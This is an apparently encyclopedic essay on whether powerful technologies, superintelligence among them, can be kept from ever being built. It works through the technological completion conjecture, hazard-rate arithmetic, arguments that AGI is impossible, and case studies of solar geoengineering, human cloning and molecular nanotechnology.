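# Whether a powerful technology can be kept from ever being built, and the case for studying its limits first

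## What it would take for a technology never to be built

Technological restraint is a decision to hold back from developing or using a technology that people could otherwise have. Governments and scientists have practised it with some weapons, methods of cooling the climate and certain experiments on living organisms. The most recent candidate for restraint is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost all domains. Some people who fear it hope that nobody will ever build it, and in 2026 legislators proposed bills to forbid it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the history of restraint, points to loose precedents for this hope, strategically promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned although many contemporaries had thought them inevitable.

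Discussions of restraint tend to confuse two decisions, relinquishment and advance study. Relinquishment means giving up the development of a technology, or the research that leads to it, because of its dangers. Advance study means working out what a technology could and could not do before anyone can build it. A government can do both, by forbidding a device while paying physicists to calculate what it would do, or it can do only one, or neither. The value of each depends partly on how likely the technology is to be built anyway.

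### Three routes to "never"

A technology may stay unbuilt because it is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, in which case no treaty is needed to prevent it. It may also stay unbuilt because nobody wants it enough. Engineers could build a solid stone pyramid twice as high as the Great Pyramid at Giza, but no one has chosen to pay for it. Or people may prevent it through law, control of materials, or a shared refusal among those who have the skills to build it.

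These reasons differ in how long they last. Physical impossibility is permanent. Lack of demand lasts only while costs and tastes stay roughly the same, and a war can change what a military will pay for within a year. Prevention lasts only if people keep renewing it after its founders have died. In practice the reasons overlap, and historians can easily mistake one for another. A government that drops an expensive and dangerous project has two motives, and its archives may not show whether either would have been enough alone.

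The word "ban" also covers several aims. Delay means the technology arrives later than it otherwise would. A moratorium is a halt that ends at a set date or when stated conditions are met. A ban on use forbids people to use the device but allows it, or the knowledge of how to make it, to exist. Indefinite prevention means stopping everyone, everywhere, from building a feasible technology, with no planned end date. Only indefinite prevention aims to keep a technology from ever being built, and it is far more demanding than the others.

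### The technological completion conjecture

The best-known reason to doubt that a feasible technology will stay unbuilt is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

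Bostrom uses "possible" to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints, and he limits his conjecture to important basic capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an online reference entry, gives a broader version that covers all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics. A single pointless capability that nobody ever acquired would refute that version but not Bostrom's.

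The conjecture is compatible with several forms of relinquishment. If humanity gave up research altogether, the condition about effort would fail, and the conjecture, being a conditional, would remain true but predict nothing. The conjecture also allows for a worldwide halt to one line of work for fifty years, since it sets no deadline. It allows for a ban on use because, as Bostrom notes, people may obtain a capability and never use it. It also allows for abandoning one technology if another later supplies the same capability.

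The conjecture does rule out an important capability remaining undeveloped forever while research in general continues. Bostrom lists this as one way the conjecture could be false, along with a capability so difficult that even endless effort would not achieve it. A permanent ban on superintelligence that left the rest of science alone would aim for the first outcome, so its supporters must either hold that the conjecture fails in at least one case or accept a much broader end to research.

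Bostrom supports the conjecture mainly by arguing that research in one field spills over into others. He compares the space of obtainable capabilities to a large box of finite volume, and research effort to sand poured into it. The sand piles up first where it is poured, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. Research elsewhere may lead indirectly to a neglected capability, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make it so easy to develop directly that a tiny effort is enough. History gives this some support, since useful knowledge has tended to accumulate from one generation to the next, with regional exceptions.

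In Bostrom's view, difficulty alone does not defeat the argument if the work can be broken into feasible steps. A lasting barrier would have to be of a special kind. For instance, a system might be so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately.

None of this proves the conjecture, and Bostrom allows that someone might find the underlying idea plausible and still look for exceptions. The sand analogy assumes an open box. A system for preventing a technology is like a lid over one corner, and whether the lid holds depends on politics, which the analogy leaves out. No finite record could refute the conjecture either, since a technology missing today may still be built later.

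For the same reason, the conjecture gives no dates. Bostrom uses the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, although we can be confident that she will reach her destination within five. With technology, however, nobody knows how long the journey is. He asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come soon, and whether they would still say no if given 200 years, or 10,000. The question is fair, but someone who fully accepts the conjecture can also believe that a given technology is five centuries away, which for most decisions governments make is as good as never.

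### The arithmetic of "never"

To get from "eventually" to a century or a millennium one needs a rate. The hazard rate of a technology, written p(t), is the chance that somebody builds it in year t if nobody has built it before. The chance that it remains unbuilt after T years is the product of the chances of getting through each year:

(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(T))

The chance that the technology is never built is the limit of this product as T grows. If the hazard is a constant 1% a year, the chance of reaching year 100 without the technology is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of reaching year 1,000 without it is about one in 23,000, and the limit is zero. A smaller constant hazard above zero has the same limit but takes longer to approach it.

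For small hazards, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the whole product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. So "never" has a chance above zero only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum over the whole future and no single year has a hazard of 100%. A hazard that starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% each year meets these conditions. Its sum is 0.01 divided by 0.02, or 0.5, which leaves a chance of about 61% that nobody ever builds the technology. Most of the danger comes early, so a world that gets through the first hundred years without building it has a chance of about 94% of never building it.

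Even if the hazard falls towards zero, the technology can still be certain to be built eventually. Suppose the hazard in year t is 1/(100 + t), which starts just under 1% and halves in about a century. The chance that the technology has not been built after T years is then exactly 100/(100 + T). This is one half after a century and 9% after a millennium, and it approaches zero as T grows. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers: unless the chance of leaving the cycle in each period falls to zero fast enough, the cycle will end with probability one.

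| Yearly hazard | Unbuilt after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Twenty independent actors at 0.1% each | 37% | 14% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(100 + t) | 67% | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 1%, shrinking by 2% each year | 73% | 65% | 61% | 61% |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody can measure the hazard rate of a technology that does not exist, and forecasters disagree widely about AI. The calculation is still useful for distinguishing policies that sound alike. Under a constant hazard of 1% a year, a twenty-year moratorium has an 82% chance of success, so a fairly leaky regime can deliver it, but the same regime is certain to fail eventually if the goal is indefinite prevention. A declining hazard does not help much if it starts high. If it begins at 5% a year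 and shrinks by 2% a year, the chance that the technology is never built is only about 8%.

So the case for indefinite prevention needs a reason why the hazard should fall, and keep falling. Inspectors might get better at finding secret projects. A safer substitute might remove the demand, or the skills might die out with the people who had them. A taboo might strengthen over time. But the spillover that Bostrom describes works against all of these, because it makes a forbidden technology easier to build each decade even if no one works on it directly. If general research continues, the hazard tends to rise unless prevention improves faster than the technology gets easier to build.

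Bostrom considers what it would take to permanently halt every technology that could carry humanity beyond its present condition. Unwillingness to develop these technologies would first have to grow strong enough to overcome the present momentum of research. The halt would then have to cover every country and underground movement and last for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it also must not itself transform the human condition, as worldwide mind control or total surveillance might. A ban on a single technology would be easier to achieve, but it would still have to be just as global and permanent.

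The hazard could fall sharply under a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. Bostrom considers this possibility in the shorter version of *The Future of Humanity*, which he wrote for a companion to the philosophy of technology. In the past, a country that stopped its own development left rivals free to overtake it and then invade it or force it to reform. A singleton would have no such rivals, and new tools of surveillance and law enforcement might protect it from revolt. Whether people should want a singleton merely to keep one technology away is a separate question, and Bostrom notes that it might increase some risks.

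Without a singleton, the number of actors matters a great deal. If twenty actors each have a 0.1% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 2%, and the chance that none has succeeded after fifty years is 37%. These figures assume that one actor's success or failure has no bearing on another's, which is seldom true. If all twenty are waiting for the same missing discovery and would all succeed in the same year, the yearly chance is only 0.1%, and the chance that none has succeeded after fifty years is 95%. Competition raises the chance that someone succeeds, because one promising programme can lead the other nineteen to spend more. A treaty also links the actors' chances, which may all be low while it stands and jump in the year it collapses.

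### Limits, and the claim that human-level AI is impossible

If a technology is impossible, its hazard is zero in every year and nobody has to prevent it. Some scholars hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human, is impossible. Judging such claims requires distinguishing two senses of the word "limits".

A limit can be physical, meaning what physics allows any device of a kind to do. For example, no heat engine working between two given temperatures can exceed a certain efficiency. A limit can also be what a particular design can do, such as the efficiency of one model of steam engine. Only a physical limit rules out every design, since another design may succeed where one fails. Both kinds of limit apply to intelligent machines. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) observes, such machines are physical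 devices, so physical law constrains them.

A claim that AGI is impossible has to cover every possible design. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue that AGI is impossible because it would have to be able to emulate human dialogue, a computer program has to implement a mathematical model, and there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue.

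The newer version, in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rests on ergodicity, a property of some random processes. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a single player who keeps betting loses about 5% a round over time, because the typical growth factor is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.949. Machine learning fits a model to past examples and relies on future cases coming from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will always differ from the training data and good past performance does not guarantee good future performance.

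Landgrebe and Smith reject the obvious reply that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. They answer that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, is a conjecture, and that a simulation would anyway require the equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. Nobody has these or could measure them. They also reject the appeal to theorems proving that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, because these theorems do not show that training will find the right network.

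Both answers are reasonable, but they are not enough to support the conclusion. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, claim that nobody can obtain the models machine intelligence would need, not that physics forbids it. On their view, machine intelligence is a case of Bostrom's capability that no effort can reach. But evolution produced human intelligence without equations for a brain, and people manage to learn from a past that differs from their future. The lack of a guarantee for a learning method does not show that it must fail.

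A second argument comes from the theory of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how humans behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including future ones. She has to find a program that, with a small but non-negligible probability, matches human behaviour slightly better than chance. If she had a fast method for this, she could also use it to solve an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which either some short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She would give the method data from the puzzle, then test what it learned on fresh data to tell quickly which case holds. But an earlier theorem established that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that the work grows explosively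 with the size of the problem, so the fast method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step between the two problems. A method that learns from human behaviour has to cope only with human behaviour, which is highly structured, but the proof requires it to cope with any data that a fast program could generate. If the proof were sound, the same argument, with the pictures in ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) in place of human behaviour, would prove that no machine can learn to classify those pictures, which machines already do. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is achievable, and he leaves open whether anyone could repair the argument. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

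Even a repaired theorem would rule out less than it seems to. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone can find it by learning from data in a realistic time. Their argument also covers only human-like behaviour, and a machine could do dangerous things in weapons research or computer intrusion without resembling a person.

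The test results of 2026 are less direct evidence on this question than either side tends to suppose. Landgrebe and Smith emphasize OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading systems had scored near 80%. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a sign that those solutions were in their training data. Leaked solutions inflate a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers it.

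Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder test using code that was not publicly available, on which leading models scored roughly 23% at its release. They concede that the greater difficulty accounts for part of the drop. The score shows a limit on what particular designs could do at that time, and it cannot support a conclusion about every possible machine. Landgrebe and Smith also describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

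The impossibility arguments therefore justify putting a little weight on a hazard of zero. Suppose someone thinks these arguments have a 10% chance of being right and otherwise expects a constant hazard of 1% a year. That person should put the chance of "never" at 10%, all of it from impossibility. If a century then passed without AGI, the same person should raise the 10% to about 23%, because such a long absence is more likely if AGI is impossible. The absence would be weaker evidence of impossibility if governments had spent the century preventing AGI.

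## Solar geoengineering and other technologies that have been held back

Many writers believe that if a useful technology is possible, somebody will soon build it. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention, in which people unaware of each other's work invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, cites surveys of hundreds of important technologies which found that independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Kelly (2010) suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. If so, one inventor or country achieves little by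 holding back.

### Simultaneous invention and the Mechanize essay

A list of independent discoveries does not give a rate, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure the rate. A survey of scientists in 1966 and records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 both suggest that another team independently duplicates about 2–3% of projects. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54–67%. But more researchers work on problems that look important. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, a figure Clancy uses as an illustration, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12%.

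For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as having changed history, and checked whether anyone else had described a workable version, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded. He found that someone had for 105 of them, and that for 72 at least two efforts worked or nearly worked. Inventors also seem to have become quicker. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces an estimate that three-quarters of 60 major inventions made after 1900 appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward to make.

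Lists like Potter's contain only things that somebody invented, so a device that everyone refused to build could not appear on one, however many people had thought of it. His figures show that one person's withdrawal rarely matters while others are trying to invent the same thing, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when nearly everyone in a field withdraws.

The boldest recent version of the argument is *The future of AI is already written*, by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people decide. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Besides simultaneous invention, they point to similarities between societies that had no contact with each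 other. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucrats and standing armies, much as the Spanish did.

Barnett and his co-authors also argue that when a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, competition forces rivals to adopt it and attempts to prevent it fail. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption failed within five years in the 1990s. They discount the restrictions on nuclear power because other fuels can replace it, whereas nothing can replace a nuclear weapon.

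Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers that the Aztecs also had the wheel, but put it on toys and kept carrying their goods. He also notes that governments paid for solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, which suggests that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. His most serious charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say a technology's advantage was decisive if it gets built and too small if it doesn't.

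Drago's charge is fair against anyone who judges the advantage afterwards, but a defender of the theory can avoid it by estimating the advantage beforehand. Other critics accept more of the theory but dispute how it is used. Keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist, argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. He thinks America, Canada and India were all bound to leave British rule, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Kulveit objects in an online comment that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, which would make past failures of coordination a poor guide.

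### How solar geoengineering would work, and who would gain

Solar geoengineering offers a test of this kind, because researchers estimated its advantages long before anyone could use it. The term covers several ways of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. McLaren's *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* lists reflective particles in the stratosphere, brighter clouds over the sea, and mirrors in space. Adding particles to the stratosphere, known as stratospheric aerosol injection, has received the most attention.

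One method of solar geoengineering imitates the cooling effect of a large volcanic eruption. Aircraft or balloons would carry sulphur dioxide or another substance to the stratosphere, where it would form a thin haze that scatters some sunlight back into space. Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts more heat per square metre. Reflecting a little over 1% more of the sunlight would therefore roughly offset a doubling. The cooling would begin within months, but the particles fall out of the stratosphere in a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped suddenly, the warming that the haze had offset would return within years, which researchers call termination shock.

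Even with the haze, carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic, and rainfall could shift. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. They said, for example, that particles could heat the stratosphere and change air circulation, making winters in northern Eurasia warmer.

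AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, takes a more favourable view. Its case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, puts the direct cost of solar geoengineering at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. It puts indirect costs, such as lost solar power, at up to about $100 billion a year. Heninger judges the risks much smaller than those of letting climate change continue, but the 40 experts would disagree.

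Even if his global figures are right, no single actor would receive the whole benefit. Heninger estimates the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year and might want to protect their market, but they would risk a backlash in the countries where they sell. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) therefore puts the temptation between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year, depending on who is deciding. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the AI Impacts cases show strong resistance to temptation. Barnett and his co-authors could also reply that a gain a country must share with its rivals is not the overwhelming advantage they have in mind.

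### How opponents stopped the experiments

Scientists proposed solar geoengineering in 1974, but most researchers avoided writing about it for the next three decades. Heninger describes a taboo, with journals publishing only one or two papers a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo with an article in 2006, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Nearly all of this work was on computer models and policy.

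The best-known outdoor experiment was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which David Keith and Frank Keutsch started at Harvard. Shaw and Stock write in *An Update on SCoPEx* that its purpose was to measure how aerosols behave in plumes in the stratosphere. The team planned to send up a balloon, release a small amount of material and observe it. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) write in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that it would have been the world's first outdoor experiment in stratospheric aerosol injection.

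Harvard set up an external advisory committee for its SCoPEx project in 2019. The team then planned a flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021 to test whether the balloon could carry the equipment that would later release particles, as *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, campaigned against it. The advisory committee recommended suspending any flight until the Swedish public, including Indigenous groups, had been given a proper say, and the Keutsch Group accepted. The Swedish Space Corporation called the flight off. Late in 2023 the researchers told the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) that they intended to suspend the project, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024.

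Opponents of Harvard's SCoPEx project prevented a balloon test. They worried less about that flight than about what it would make possible. Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), calls the anxiety about what such experiments "will lead to next" very well-founded. Consent was also an issue, and the Indigenous Environmental Network's *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard’s Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* (2024) accused the project of consistently choosing Indigenous territories as test sites.

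Some opponents want governments to formalise this restraint. In 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or deploy it, and would oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies. The proposal would still allow general climate research, including modelling. It has no end date, so it aims to prevent the technology indefinitely, but no state has yet turned it into a treaty. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, countries of the Global South blocked what Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024) calls a push to legitimise solar geoengineering.

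### Why large countries never came to want it

Opponents of solar geoengineering most often argue that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions and that there is no global governance to keep it from causing conflicts. Heninger doubts that either worry explains why governments have held back, because countries already do less about emissions than their own interests justify, and large countries often act when international law is unclear.

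His own explanation is that most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and they write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which do not recommend experiments. Government funding agencies rely on those reports and on local climate scientists, so they seldom pay for the research. When somebody proposes an experiment anyway, a few environmental groups persuade advisory committees or governments to refuse it. Without outdoor experiments, nobody can measure how well the method works or how dangerous it is, and large countries will not risk the climate on such an untested method. By stopping the research, opponents kept demand for the technology from developing, so they never had to defeat a government that wanted to use it.

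Korzekwa points out that this opposition is circular. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody has shown this because opponents have blocked even small experiments. Such circular opposition can keep a technology out of use for a long time without any treaty, so the technology's absence is no evidence that the fears about it were right.

Governments lose little by waiting to deploy solar geoengineering, because the damage from warming is still fairly small and the cooling would start within months. So Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it, but he thinks this cannot explain the lack of research. The case is therefore strong evidence that scientists and small campaigns can stop experiments, but weaker evidence that they can stop a government that urgently wants to deploy the technology.

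Since Heninger wrote, the restraint has come under more pressure. In January 2023 Mexico's government announced a ban in response to a balloon launch the previous April. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* recounts that the founder of a start-up called Make Sunsets had released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, hoping that they would burst and begin to cool the planet. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million from investors. That year Florida made it a crime to release substances to alter the weather or climate. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) warn about uncoordinated injections "with no governance framework".

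Private money weakens the mechanism Heninger describes, because a company with its own investors does not need a funding agency that follows the IPCC. The company still needs somewhere to fly from, and it needs a government as a customer if it wants to be paid for cooling the planet. Governments have stayed away for lack of evidence, which company tests could supply if their results were convincing.

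### Does studying a technology make people more likely to build it?

Heninger and the opponents of SCoPEx agree that experiments come before deployment and that blocking experiments tends to block deployment. This implies that allowing experiments makes deployment more likely, which is the most serious objection to advance study. Solar geoengineering is the best case for testing that objection, because people have studied the technology for decades without using it.

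One form of the objection is a slippery-slope argument. Critics warn, Undark reports, that outdoor experiments could lead step by step to a billionaire or a single country using the technology without the public's agreement. Each step trains specialists, improves equipment and creates people whose careers depend on the next step. The history since 2006 only partly supports this argument. Papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50, but the only stratospheric experiments that scientists had proposed by 2023 did not take place. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, also shut down a test of a machine that sprayed sea salt to brighten clouds. If there is a slippery slope, opponents have been able to stop it between calculations and outdoor tests.

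Another form of the objection is moral hazard, a term from insurance. People who are insured against a loss have less reason to guard against it. Similarly, a country that expects to cool the planet later may do less to cut emissions now. This harm could occur even if nobody ever deployed the technology, since believing that it will work would be enough. Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, complains that people usually misuse the term, and adds that some of the extra risk may be sensible, as when a driver wearing a seat belt goes a little faster and arrives sooner.

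The experimental evidence is thin and mostly concerns public opinion. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* reports that balanced information about the technology did not lower average support for cutting emissions. A reply on the mailing list where the study circulated makes the good objection that elites will settle policy on solar geoengineering in most countries, and public opinion formed by reading a fair summary may have little influence on them. An oil company could also use the technology as a reason to delay emissions cuts without describing it in a balanced way. The study is some evidence against a large public reaction, but it doesn't show how governments and companies would respond.

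A committee of the US National Research Council weighed the same risk and hesitantly favoured more research. It concluded, in a passage quoted by The Nation's *Scientists*, that the risks of climate change now appeared to outweigh the moral hazard of a well-designed and well-governed research programme. *This technology could alter the entire planet* reports that some supporters go further and see a "moral obligation" at least to explore the option, because rich countries caused most of the warming and poor ones will suffer most from it. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by a former supporter of research, questions whether even research is wise. It argues that no clear threshold would show governments when the emergency had come, and that catastrophic warming is less plausible than the public debate assumes, which would make research less valuable.

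Research can make a technology much more likely to be deployed, as the objectors say, and still reduce the chance of a harmful deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that the technology would do more harm than good, and that without research the chance of deployment is 5% whether it is harmful or not. The chance of a harmful deployment is then 3.5%. Now suppose that research reveals whether the technology is harmful, and that the chance of deployment rises to 40% if it is not and falls to 1% if it is. The total chance of deployment rises from 5% to 12.7%, but the chance of a harmful deployment falls from 3.5% to 0.7%.

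The result depends on people heeding unfavourable findings. If research builds up so much equipment and ambition that the chance of deployment after such findings is 10%, the chance of a harmful deployment doubles to 7%. Supporters of research tend to assume that governments will act on the findings, while opponents tend to assume that momentum will override them. Rules about who may run experiments and who can stop them affect which assumption is closer to the truth. Jinnah and colleagues argue that setting such rules in advance, in a standard or centralised way, can also reduce tensions around small experiments.

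However, the argument against study is much stronger for someone who thinks any deployment would be a disaster, because they care about the total chance of deployment. Many opponents of superintelligence take this view of it, which is one reason people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence in the debates over superintelligence and solar geoengineering.

### Human reproductive cloning

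Defenders of restraint cite human cloning more often than any other case, and Barnett and his co-authors concede that it "appears to be a genuine counterexample". Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries have banned the cloning of human beings, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and no human clone has been confirmed.

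Barnett and his co-authors reply that cloning offers no quick advantage, since it would take decades, perhaps centuries, to make a country more competitive. Only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both points carry weight. A government that cloned its best scientist today would wait more than twenty years to learn whether the child wanted to do science. The procedure also fails often in animals, so any doctor who tried it on people would put mothers and children at risk. If the chance of a human clone being born were 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in thirty years, and even at 5% a year there would be a 21% chance. Cloning shows that revulsion and law can restrain rival countries when none of them would gain much by defecting, which is a real achievement but an easier one than stopping a weapon.

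### What the collections of cases can show

Two projects have tried to go beyond single examples. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Verfassungsblog essay on the history of restraint, has assembled a list of about 160 candidates. His essay covers long delays as well as abandonment, with causes ranging from fear of the risks to a quarrel between ministries. It includes mechanical sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, which was never built. It also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, because those states gave them up.

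AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a much narrower test. A technology qualifies only if some actor had reason to expect substantial value from it but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Moral concerns and danger to strangers count as reasons, but simple cost does not. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then study the promising ones in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that have been investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and a longer set that are only plausible, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

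In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but researchers ran none for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. He attributes this partly to regulators' incentives, since they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. From the three cases, he also concludes that social norms can deter companies more than fines do, that a few prestigious scientists can open or close a field while it is small, and that a technology people are not allowed to use improves slowly because nobody learns by building it.

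Neither collection supports an estimate of how often restraint succeeds. Many of the listed technologies were unprofitable or had better substitutes. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to a culture that found petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time also limited their range. The United States had already put copper needles into orbit to relay radio signals when it gave up Project Westford, and communications satellites did the job better. The Soviet Union cancelled its plan for a national computer network, but the internet was developed elsewhere. In these cases, a country or an industry took another route, and the capability still arrived.

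The record is also short. Engineers have known about solar geoengineering for about fifty years. In the earlier table, a technology with a constant hazard of 1% a year has a 61% chance of remaining unbuilt for that long. Fifty years of restraint is therefore good evidence against a hazard of 5% or 10% a year, but only weak evidence that the hazard is zero rather than 1%.

Counts of successful restraint can be too low or too high. Maas argues that historians undercount restraint because weapons that nobody built get less attention than treaties that failed. People also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. But a government can announce that it has given something up and continue in secret, as Korzekwa notes of Soviet research on biological weapons, so some apparent successes may be undiscovered failures. Without knowing how many successes are overlooked and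 how many failures are hidden, nobody can say what share of attempts succeed.

The causes of restraint are more useful than the number of cases, because one can check whether they are present in a new case. Maas finds that states have more readily given up technologies unilaterally when development was long, the benefits were uncertain and no intermediate step was profitable. Solar geoengineering fits that description fairly well, but AI does not, since companies sell each intermediate version. Korzekwa adds that the taboo on geoengineering acted on a small field at an early stage, whereas AI already employs many researchers who have built careers on it. He also argues that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine.

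## Molecular nanotechnology and the proposal to study limits first

Solar geoengineering remains unused partly because its opponents blocked experiments that might have created demand for it. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects by putting every atom in a chosen place, also remains unbuilt, although no government has banned it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made it famous in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. He argued that the technology would be enormously useful but could also destroy all life, that nobody could stop its development, and that people should therefore work out its limits before it arrived. Drexler (2006) reissued the book as *Engines of Creation 2.0*, with a letter about the twenty years since.

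### Assemblers, and what copying would do

Manufacturers usually handle atoms in bulk, and even the tiny transistors of the 1980s each contained trillions of them. Drexler proposed molecular machines that would hold a reactive molecule against a workpiece at exactly the right spot so that a bond formed only there, a process called mechanosynthesis. An assembler, as he called it, would be a programmable machine that could repeat this process to build a solid object a few atoms at a time.

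Drexler's main evidence for assemblers was that cells already contain something similar. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids into a protein in the order the strand specifies. An assembler would use many more kinds of molecule, attach them anywhere on the workpiece, and make things out of metal, ceramic or diamond. He had argued in a 1981 paper that the ability to design proteins would open a path to such machinery. Engineers would use protein machines to build tougher machines, and use those to build assemblers.

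In his 2006 letter, Drexler estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make its own weight in products in a few hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost. Solar-electric sheeting would cost about one cent per square metre. He also expected cell-sized medical devices and better spacecraft.

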